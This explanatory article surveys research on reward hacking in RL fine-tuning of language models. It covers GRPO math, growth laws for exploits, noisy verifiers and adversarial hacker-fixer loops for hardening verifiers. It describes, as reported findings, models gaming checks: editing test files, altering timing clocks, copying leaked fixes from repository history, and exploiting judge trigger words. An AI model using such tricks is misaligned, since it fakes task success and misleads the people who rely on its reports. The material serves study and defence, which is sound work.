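# Reward hacking and verifier gaming in RL fine-tuning: why a hardened verifier can still be exploited

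## What is a verifier in RL fine-tuning, and what does it mean to game one?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure called the verifier grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier may be a program, such as a set of tests run on submitted code, or a second language model with grading instructions. Either one is an imperfect proxy for what the designers want. Reward hacking is gaining reward by means that do not accomplish the intended task. Verifier gaming is reward hacking that works by getting the verifier to accept work it should reject.

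### The training loop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as an instruction in ordinary language together with a verifier and a reference solution. During training, the policy, which is the model being trained, receives the instruction and makes several complete attempts at the task, called rollouts. On a maths question, a rollout is some reasoning and a final answer. On a coding task, it can run to dozens of steps in which the policy opens files, runs commands and edits code. The transcript is the full record of a rollout, including the messages, tool calls and final output. Most verifiers score only the final answer or the state in which the policy left the files. This score is the reward, and an update then makes the policy more likely to produce rollouts like those that scored well.

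Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the version of this loop in which the score comes from an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. The usual method until then scored outputs with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a verification function *v*, and trained the policy to maximise the average of

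*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the output, and the KL term measures how far the policy π has drifted from the model it started as, π_ref. The constant β sets the price of drifting. The function *v* pays a fixed amount (10, in those experiments) for a correct output and nothing otherwise. "Correct" has a narrow meaning here. For grade-school maths problems the function extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the known answer, so a right number at the end of bad reasoning earns the full 10. The report also noted some overoptimisation: with a lower β the model drifted further, and its average score across a wide set of evaluations typically fell.

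*Tulu 3* used an older update rule that needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one, because it compares each rollout with others on the same task. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, drew 16 outputs for each question and gave output *i*, with reward *r_i*, the advantage

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

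Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and 4 of 16 rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. If one of the four passes is a fake, its advantage is also +1.73, because the advantage is calculated from the verifier's verdicts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) adds that a group in which every rollout passes, or none does, gives no learning signal apart from the drift penalty. The policy therefore learns from tasks on which the verifier passes some rollouts and fails others, and a wrong verdict on one of those tasks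 directly affects the update.

### True reward, proxy reward and hacking

The true reward of an output is the score it would get from a perfect measure of what the designers intended. The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives. A pass-or-fail verifier can make these differ by accepting a wrong output (a false positive), which reinforces bad work, or by rejecting a right one (a false negative), which penalises good work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both errors as noise in the reward. Gaming concerns false positives, but false negatives become a concern again whenever someone makes a verifier stricter.

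The current use of "reward hacking" goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who listed it among five practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used it to describe an objective with an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, a hypothetical office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes. They argued that such cases have recurring causes and shouldn't each be treated as one designer's mistake. A reward may depend on an incomplete view of the world, or come from a learned model that gives absurdly high values to some inputs. It may also rest on a correlation that no longer holds when the reward is strongly optimised. A robot whose reward rises with the amount of bleach it uses, for instance, can pour the bleach down the drain. Finally, because something physical has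 to compute the reward, an agent with enough access can interfere with the computation.

A formal definition followed six years later. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

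*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is another cleaning robot, in a house where each of three rooms is worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no such pair of policies exists. If it rewards only the attic, then switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy can therefore omit part of the true reward without harm, as long as the omitted part never outweighs what remains.

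Their main theorem leaves few such harmless cases. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities as language models do, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Otherwise, there is some pair of policies for which switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The theorem doesn't show that training would ever make that switch, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved.

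Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the 2022 definition to verifiers. The proxy is the probability that the verifier accepts an output, the true return is the probability that the output is correct, and a training run hacks its reward when acceptance rises while correctness falls. By that standard, a run in which cheating and honest success both increase is not hacking. Work on coding agents mostly applies the term to single rollouts, regardless of how the averages change. The single-rollout sense is more useful for repairing a verifier, because a repair has to start from a specific bad output that passed.

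### One coding task and four places to fail

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes a task based on a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Astropy computes a matrix that records which outputs of a model depend on which inputs, but the matrix is wrong when one composite model is nested inside another. The policy gets the repository and a description of the problem, and has to fix the code.

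Verifiers for tasks like this usually come from a repair that a human developer has already made. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) takes a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) that refers to a bug report, and splits it into the fix and the tests that arrived with it. They return the repository to its broken state for the policy to work on and use the tests as the core of the verifier. A verifier qualifies if it rejects the broken code and accepts the developer's repaired code. Its builders therefore know its verdict on one wrong version of the repository and one right version, but not on the thousands of other versions that a policy might submit.

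The check may cover too little. Suppose the Astropy tests include three nested models. A patch that returns the right matrix for those three and nonsense for a fourth will pass, because the tests don't cover any other inputs.

The policy may be able to alter the tests or tools that the verifier relies on, as happened on the Astropy task. Zeng and colleagues had moved the grading into a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, but the policy's whole working directory was moved with it, and test files in that directory could replace the genuine ones. The verifier checked that the tests passed but not that they were the genuine tests. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar flaw in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors. Its verifier measured speed with a clock that the submitted program could change, and never checked the clock.

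The answer may leak into the environment. A code repository includes its own history, and a careless copy can contain the developer's later fix. Zeng and colleagues note that agents have retrieved answers this way on SWE-bench, a widely used set of repair tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) lists hidden solutions and readable tests as two common openings in the command-line tasks of Terminal Bench. Leakage doesn't fit neatly into the definition of a false positive, because the copied patch may be correct. The verifier just didn't detect where it came from. The Qwen Team describes false positives "at the behavior level", which implies that the designers wanted the agent to do the debugging as well as produce the fix. A copied patch is good enough if they only want a working library, but rewarding it during training teaches the policy to look up answers.

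A model judge may respond to features unrelated to quality. Unit tests cannot settle whether a web page looks right and responds properly to clicks, so the Qwen Team had a language model grade screenshots and source code against a checklist. During training, policies wrote longer and longer code, and their scores rose with its length. This judge could not see the page in use. When the team switched to a judge that scored recordings of the page running in a live browser, output length stayed stable. DeepSeek-AI had similar trouble with neural reward models and did not use them for reasoning tasks; *DeepSeek-R1* cites their susceptibility to reward hacking in large-scale training as a reason.

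In 2016, Amodei and colleagues anticipated the thin check under the heading of partly observed goals, the tampered check under interference with the reward's implementation, and the gullible judge under learned rewards. Their list has no close counterpart to the leaked answer, perhaps because their example was a cleaning robot, whose task has no answer key.

### Accidents and deliberate shortcuts

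One policy might misunderstand the bug, write the earlier patch that works for three nested models and no others, and pass because the tests are too weak to expose the mistake. Another might read the tests and write the same patch to satisfy those three cases. The Qwen Team reserve "reward hacking" for the second case, where the policy actively exploits a weakness in the tests, and treat the first as an ordinary false positive that arises passively from deficient tests. Moya and colleagues instead count every accepted wrong response as a hack.

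Each usage suits a different purpose. A verifier that rewards final outputs gives the same score to an honest mistake and a deliberate shortcut, and the update reinforces both equally, so the distinction doesn't matter for a theory of what training does to a policy. It does matter to someone choosing a repair. Better tests would catch the honest mistake, but they may do nothing about a policy that looks for the answer elsewhere, and somebody has to read the transcript to discover that it did. "Active" here describes the steps in the transcript and doesn't require a view about what a model wants.

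An automated review of transcripts from the Qwen Team's Qwen-Turbo gives some idea of how common the active kind is. Of all rollouts on the training tasks, 59.99% passed the verifier.

| Behaviour in the transcript | Share of rollouts (%) | Share of these that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Tampering with the evaluation machinery | 8.25 | 41.47 |
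| Looking up an external fix | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.32 | 72.34 |

The team had already hardened these environments by removing later commits from the histories and cutting network access for tasks that did not need it. Rollouts with tampering passed less often than average, which the team took as a sign that the hardening had made tampering less effective. That may be right, but the pattern would look the same if the policy tampered mainly on tasks it could not solve. Rollouts that retrieved a finished solution passed about 12 percentage points more often than average, but they were few, and the overall correlation with passing was weak (0.054, where 1 is a perfect match). The figures don't show how many of the passes would have happened anyway, but they do show that this model regularly looked for ways round the task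 even after the obvious openings had been closed.

### Known exploits and unknown ones

Hardening means changing a verifier or its environment so that known exploits no longer earn reward, but unknown exploits can remain. One task in SETA, a collection of command-line exercises, asks for a virtual display that offers three screen resolutions. Zhong and colleagues found three independent ways to pass without setting one up. The verifier accepted a package's name in the list of installed software without testing that the package did anything. It accepted a running process based on its label. It also accepted the printed report of the resolutions without checking the program that printed it. Fixing any one of these checks leaves the other two unchanged, and none of the fixes would establish that a display exists. More broadly, Zeng and colleagues' audit of 1,860 tasks found exploitable verifiers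 in 22% of them.

Each repair to a verifier addresses an exploit already found by a person, an attacking model or a reviewer of old transcripts. Training can also reward exploits that no attacker has tried, because, as Moya and colleagues show, the expected reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts an output, regardless of whether the accepted outputs are correct. Amodei and colleagues described the typical reward function as a static object that cannot respond to a system's attempts to game it, and a hardened verifier is equally static between repairs. Meanwhile, the policy changes at every step and keeps producing new samples. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 outputs a step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. In a run like that, a wrong output that the hardening missed earns full reward the first time it appears.

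## Why does training find and spread a flaw that was rare at the start?

An exploit that the policy produces once in 10,000 rollouts might seem too rare to matter. However, under GRPO the weight of a success depends on how many other rollouts in its group also passed. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 exploits the verifier and the other 15 fail. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16) = √15/16, so the exploit has an advantage of

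(1 − 1/16) / (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

and each failure has an advantage of −1/√15, or about −0.26. More generally, when *k* of the 16 rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((16 − *k*)/*k*). On an easy task where 14 honest rollouts pass alongside the exploit, *k* is 15 and the exploit's advantage is only 0.26. The same cheat gets 15 times as much weight on the hard task, where the update also has no honest success to reinforce.

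The policy has to produce the exploit before training can spread it. If 1 in 10,000 outputs uses the exploit, a group of 16 has about a 1 in 625 chance of containing one. A run with 512 outputs a step, like the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would produce one about every 20 steps if every task allowed the exploit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that a response with an initial probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because training in their model only reweights what the policy already samples.

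### A growth law for exploits

Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection and relate it to the replicator equation, a standard model of how types with above-average fitness spread through a population. In its usual form, the probability *p_i* of behaviour *i* changes at the rate

d*p_i*/d*t* = *p_i* (*f_i* − *f̄*)

where *f_i* is the fitness of that behaviour and *f̄* is the average fitness over all behaviours. Here, fitness can stand for average reward. Suppose the policy has two behaviours. Exploiting the verifier always passes, so its fitness is 1. Trying honestly passes with probability *s*, so its fitness is *s*. Dividing each behaviour's equation by its own probability gives the growth rate of the logarithm of that probability, and subtracting one from the other removes the average:

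d/d*t* log(*p*_exploit / *p*_honest) = 1 − *s*

The log-odds of exploiting therefore grow at a rate equal to the failure rate of honest attempts, 1 − *s*. An exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 has log-odds of −9.21, so it takes 9.21/(1 − *s*) units of time to reach even odds, where the log-odds are 0. That is about 10 units when honest attempts succeed 10% of the time and about 92 units when they succeed 90% of the time.

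Hard tasks are likely to be hacked first, because an exploit earns only slightly more reward than honest work on an easy task, but on a hard task almost nothing else earns any. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes some experimental support from Wu and Tang's work on policies that can modify their own evaluator. Early attempts to cheat failed and the policy backed off, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

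The growth law assumes that the exploit always works and that the policy can select it as a single behaviour. It also ignores sampling noise and the penalty for drifting from the original model. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the exploit did not always work at first, which is why hacking became less common before it spread.

The law also lets a rare behaviour grow at the same proportional rate as a common one. The version that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO has an extra factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny when *p* is tiny, because a behaviour that rarely appears contributes little to the average update. With that factor included and the division by the standard deviation left out, an exploit takes about 11,000 units to climb from 1 in 10,000 to even odds at *s* = 0.1, and about 100,000 at *s* = 0.9. It still reaches even odds about nine times sooner on the hard task, but the extra factor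 makes a rare exploit far slower to take off. Neither set of figures is a forecast in training steps.

A more serious idealisation is that *s* stays fixed. In real training, honest attempts improve. Moya and colleagues work through a case with three possible responses, one correct, one a hack and one that the verifier rejects, where the policy can raise the probability of each directly. The log-odds of the hack against the correct response then change at the rate

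(1 − *p_G* − *p_H*)(*p_H* − *p_G*)

where *p_G* and *p_H* are the probabilities of the correct response and the hack. A hack that starts out rarer than the correct response loses ground to it, even though the verifier pays the same for both. This contradicts the simple growth law for tasks that the policy can learn to solve. The two models agree about tasks that it can't solve, since correct responses there may be rarer than even a rare hack.

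### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues work out when hacking lowers correctness by tracking the probability *p* that the verifier accepts a response and the share *q* of accepted responses that are hacks. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so the probability of a correct response is *p*(1 − *q*). When *p* is 50% and *q* is 20%, the share of correct responses is 40%. If *p* then rises to 60% and *q* to 30%, correctness rises slightly, to 42%. If *q* rises to 40% instead, correctness falls to 36%, even though the average reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

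In general, correctness falls whenever

*p* · d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t*

The left side of the inequality is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. Moya and colleagues prove that a training run meets their definition of reward hacking exactly when this inequality holds at some point during training. The proof assumes idealised training, with exact, continuous updates and a fixed verifier.

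They also ask what makes the hacked share grow. Write *g*, *h* and *n* for the gradients, with respect to the policy's parameters, of the log-probabilities of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The hacked share grows when

(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*‖*h* − *g*‖² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task works against the hack. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so for given gradients, a larger share pushes the model more strongly towards hacking. Whether a rare hack spreads depends heavily on leakage, because hack bias is small while *q* is small.

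The experiments fit this explanation. The first set used contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the policy sees a situation and chooses a response. When hacks made up half of the accepted responses at the start, correctness fell throughout the recorded interval. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined. At 10%, correctness and reward both improved.

For the language-model experiment, they trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so a copied hint would pass. Before RL, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected ones. After 20 rounds of GRPO the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.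 (A variant that added independent audits of accepted responses did far better.)

Correct responses nearly disappeared even though they started out as common as hacks and earned the same reward, presumably because copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules. But the team had demonstrated the hack thousands of times more often than 1 in 10,000 and put a hint towards it in every prompt. The experiment is good evidence that training can amplify a common hack until almost nothing else remains, but we can infer little from it about whether training would have found a rare one.

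### Are noisy verifiers tolerable?

Several experiments suggest that verifiers with substantial error rates don't ruin training, which is surprising if any accepted error can spread. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They set a noise rate, which was the probability of inverting every test result for a whole group of rollouts. They scored the trained models with the correct tests on 90 held-out problems. Training without noise gave a score of 0.890. At every noise rate they tried up to 20%, the score was within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. Performance dropped substantially from 40% upwards. These differences are uncertain, and at 20% noise the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

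The advantage formula shows why training tolerates noisy rewards. Inverting all the rewards in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε)*A*. At 20% noise that is 0.6*A*, so the average update is smaller but still points in the right direction.

Rad and colleagues reach a related result for errors that strike individual responses. They summarise a verifier by

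*J* = TPR − FPR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct responses it accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of incorrect responses it accepts. When *J* is positive, their model predicts that the policy eventually learns the task, and noise only slows it down. When *J* is zero it learns nothing, and when *J* is negative it gets worse. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.6 and should be perfectly usable.

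The prediction roughly holds, with important exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.85% without noise. But inverting the rewards on 30% of questions made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, even though its *J* was still positive. Training budgets are also finite, so a slower run may end at a lower score.

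All of these errors were random, meaning that a wrong answer's content didn't affect its chance of being accepted. Real verifiers mostly make systematic errors, which depend on the answer's content. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on sums of several decimal numbers, where the true reward could always be computed. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier. The team then built one error at a time into the verifier.

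| Error in the verifier | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| Random flips at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi give the scores for the two keywords: 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

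If the verifier's errors are random, every wrong answer has the same expected reward, so the policy can raise its reward only by producing more right answers. A systematic false positive gives one kind of wrong answer the same reward as a right answer, while other wrong answers get nothing. The policy can then also raise its reward by producing more of that kind, and it will do so if that is easier than solving the task.

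Training can also raise a verifier's false positive rate if the errors are systematic. A random false positive rate of 20% stays at 20% throughout training, but when Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses, the rate climbed to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then passed, so the policy had little left to learn from. This means that *J*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, can fall during training even if it was high at the start. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain trigger and rejects all other wrong answers. If 5% of the policy's wrong answers contain the trigger at first, the false positive rate is 5%. If training leads the policy to use the trigger in all its wrong answers, the rate becomes 100% and *J* can be no higher than zero.

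A verifier's initial false positive rate is a poor guide to how much its flaw will hurt training. The near-miss verifier accepted errors on both sides of the right answer. Halving the accepted range, so that it allowed errors on only one side, lowered the initial false positive rate but made the results worse, especially for OLMo. The narrower range seems to have pushed the model systematically towards answers that were too high or too low.

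False negatives did much less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words, which the language detector failed to recognise as English. Both then improved at the sums. These workarounds were also systematic, but the models could use them and still get the answer right.

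The difference between the two keywords comes down to the same point. The models did not just add a word to their usual answers. With "Certainly" as the trigger, they opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and followed it with an arbitrary number presented as its output. Egashira and colleagues capture this with a trigger's conditional advantage:

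*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\*(*y*) over outputs *y* that contain trigger *t*

where *A*\* is the advantage calculated from the true reward. A positive value means that outputs containing the trigger tend to be better than average at the real task. Across a range of three-token triggers, common ones with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse and common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a positive value spread along with correct answers.

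Rare triggers with a negative value faded and did no damage. This is evidence against the idea that training finds every flaw, and it matches the three-response case in which a hack rarer than the correct response becomes less common. But the team chose triggers from a pool that appeared in 5 to 15% of the starting model's outputs, and used a task that the models could learn well. So we can't tell from this result what would happen to a much rarer exploit on a task where the model has stopped improving by legitimate means.

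The finding that an imperfect verifier is good enough holds, within limits, for errors that the policy can't influence. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871 on the held-out problems, not far below clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. These are single runs, and they don't show a specific exploit, but the pattern fits what we would expect if the policy was learning the weak judge's mistakes.

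Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. A weak verifier may therefore do little harm. They describe an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward but left held-out accuracy unchanged, and the probability of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. In another experiment they describe, by Li, Wu and Liu, a policy trained against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in only 5 of 10 runs on a maths dataset, mostly onto empty outputs. Because the judge had the same weakness in all ten runs, whether training finds a flaw seems to depend partly on luck.

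### Models that barely learned to hack

Researchers have sometimes had trouble producing reward hacking on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. A separate, secure verifier measured whether a solution was genuine. The problem descriptions included hints, written to look like specifications or error messages, from which a model could work out the flaw. The team mainly trained the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, varying the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

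In the reported training run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests missed.

This is hard to explain if an available exploit inevitably takes over. The models may have been unable to find the exploits, but the team's next experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete. They fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Two models with similar ability to hack when asked differed greatly in how often they did it unasked. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell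 below 5%.

The growth law depends on how often the model hacks without being asked, because that rate sets the starting probability. A model that can hack on request may almost never do so in an ordinary rollout, and the training run may end before the exploit becomes common. EleutherAI could not elicit high rates of hacking in any run it could feasibly study. A lab with a much larger budget would draw many more samples, so the result is weaker evidence about training at that scale.

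### Hacks learned before RL begins

A model can also start RL with a tendency to hack that it learned earlier. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. The verifier checked that the test passed, but not that the problem and the test were still the original ones. A separate calculation, hidden from the policy, checked whether the submitted expression solved the original problem.

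Of eight models that went straight into RL, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the game, which matches EleutherAI's experience.

The team then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which is a common way to prepare a model before RL. They had collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were hacks, since o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. The filter missed the hacks because it used the same verifier that o4-mini had exploited.

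After fine-tuning, the models' hacking rates were still close to zero, so a check just before RL would have found almost nothing wrong. Within 100 steps of RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began exploiting the verifier, and their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90% during training. As hacking spread, some models stopped improving at the game, and others stopped producing correct solutions they had produced earlier.

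Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and smaller models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20%. To test whether the resistant models had seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained on a higher share of hacks began hacking earlier in RL. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three mixtures, including the one with 100 hacks. The original set had contained nearly twice as many hacks, but also far more honest solutions. For these small models, the concentration of hacks seems to matter more than the number.

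The earlier data also influenced which exploit the policy used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose earlier training data included o4-mini's hacks, cheated almost entirely by tampering with the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through RL alone, never tampered with the test and instead changed the target number in the problem. The verifier detected neither change, so both exploits were available to both models and earned full reward. RL therefore put little pressure on the policy to switch from the exploit it already produced more often.

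### What else the policy learns

An update that reinforces an exploit changes parameters that the model uses for every task, so its effects can extend beyond the flaw that earned the reward. In a small-scale example, EleutherAI's fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B used types of exploit that were absent from its training data, without being prompted to.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether hacking also carries over between tasks. They took models trained with RL on the arithmetic game and gave them ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, which had not been part of that training. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. A monitoring model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The hacking carried over, but the models now fitted their solutions to the visible tests rather than altering the test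 file or the problem.

A model that learns to hack its verifier may also behave worse in situations that involve no verifier. Moya and colleagues cite two studies on how far learned hacking can spread. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) studied its spread to reward tampering, where a model interferes with the calculation of its own reward. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) linked it to broader misalignment. If that link holds in general, repairing a flawed verifier after a training run won't be enough, because the model will keep whatever else it learned from exploiting the flaw.

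## How do adversarial rounds harden a verifier?

If a model keeps what it learned from an exploit, the best time to find the exploit is before training. The most direct way is to ask a capable model to cheat. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Terminal Wrench* on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public collections, adding an instruction to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts turned up 395 tasks with at least one suspected hack. The team then attacked those tasks again, with more attempts at each, and confirmed that 331 were hackable.

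Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all served as blind attackers, meaning that they saw the task but not the verifier's source. Models told to cheat sometimes did the work instead, so a pass did not prove that an attacker had cheated. In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 honest solutions and 1,119 hacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 38 honest solutions and 1,495 hacks. A judge model therefore assessed the passing transcripts and classified 3,632 of 4,848 (75%) as hacks. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

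In 2,243 of the hacks, the output passed the tests but contained no real logic. One verifier checked that a configuration file contained a required setting but not that the setting was active, so a commented-out line passed. Another tested a disk-monitoring script on files whose names revealed the right diagnosis, so a script could pass without reading any diagnostic data.

### How many tasks are hackable?

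Three papers give counts from this audit, and the counts disagree.

| | Bercovich and colleagues, April | Zhong and colleagues, June | Zeng and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hackable tasks | 331 (18%) | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| Hackable in Terminal Bench 2.0, of 89 | 14 | 13 | 47 |
| Hack transcripts | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

Double counting explains a little of the increase. The June total of 1,968 includes 108 tasks that appear in two collections, and without the duplicates the June share would be 17%. The rest of the increase comes from Terminal Bench and related benchmarks, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 85 in June to 171 in October. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for this rise, but it doesn't seem to come from new attacks, since the number of hack transcripts stayed the same.

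The difference between 16% and 22% matters little in practice for the whole collection. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the two figures are 15% and 53% of the tasks, and the papers give no way to choose between them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* notes that the maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, so neither figure describes the current version.

The audit also measures only whether a model can cheat when it tries. EleutherAI's experiments showed that a model can be quite able to hack when asked and still rarely do it unasked, so even if 22% of tasks are hackable, a policy wouldn't necessarily hack 22% of them.

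### Why one patch is not enough

The virtual-display task has three independent exploits, so a single round of attack and repair leaves two of them in place. Finding each remaining exploit takes another attack on the latest repaired verifier.

Zhong and colleagues automated this work in June 2026 with three language-model agents. In each adversarial round, a hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, and a fixer changes the verifier to reject the hack. A solver then attempts the task honestly to check that it is still possible.

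Before the first round, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task. If it fails all four, the team drops the task, because a solver that cannot pass the original verifier is no use for testing a repaired one.

1. **Attack.** The hacker has up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, the next one starts with a summary of what the hacker tried and the verifier's output. The attack ends as soon as an attempt earns the reward.
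2. **Patch.** The fixer receives the successful attempt and the verifier's source. It may edit the tests and the files that define the software environment, but it cannot edit the task's instruction or the reference solution. If it considers the attempt honest, it leaves the verifier alone.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task once against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the system discards the patch, and in the next round the fixer tries again to block the same hack, with a record of the solver's failure to work from.

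The process stops when the hacker fails three times in a row within a round, when the fixer judges three successive attacks to be honest solutions, or after 10 rounds. The system labels the task "robust" in the first two cases, but in the first case the label means only that this hacker failed three times in a row.

Three failed attempts in a row are weak evidence that no exploit remains. If each attempt had an independent probability *a* of finding a remaining exploit, all three would fail with probability (1 − *a*)³, which is 73% when *a* is 10% and 34% when *a* is 30%. The attempts are not independent, because the hacker can learn from earlier ones, but the process will often stop while the hacker could still find an exploit.

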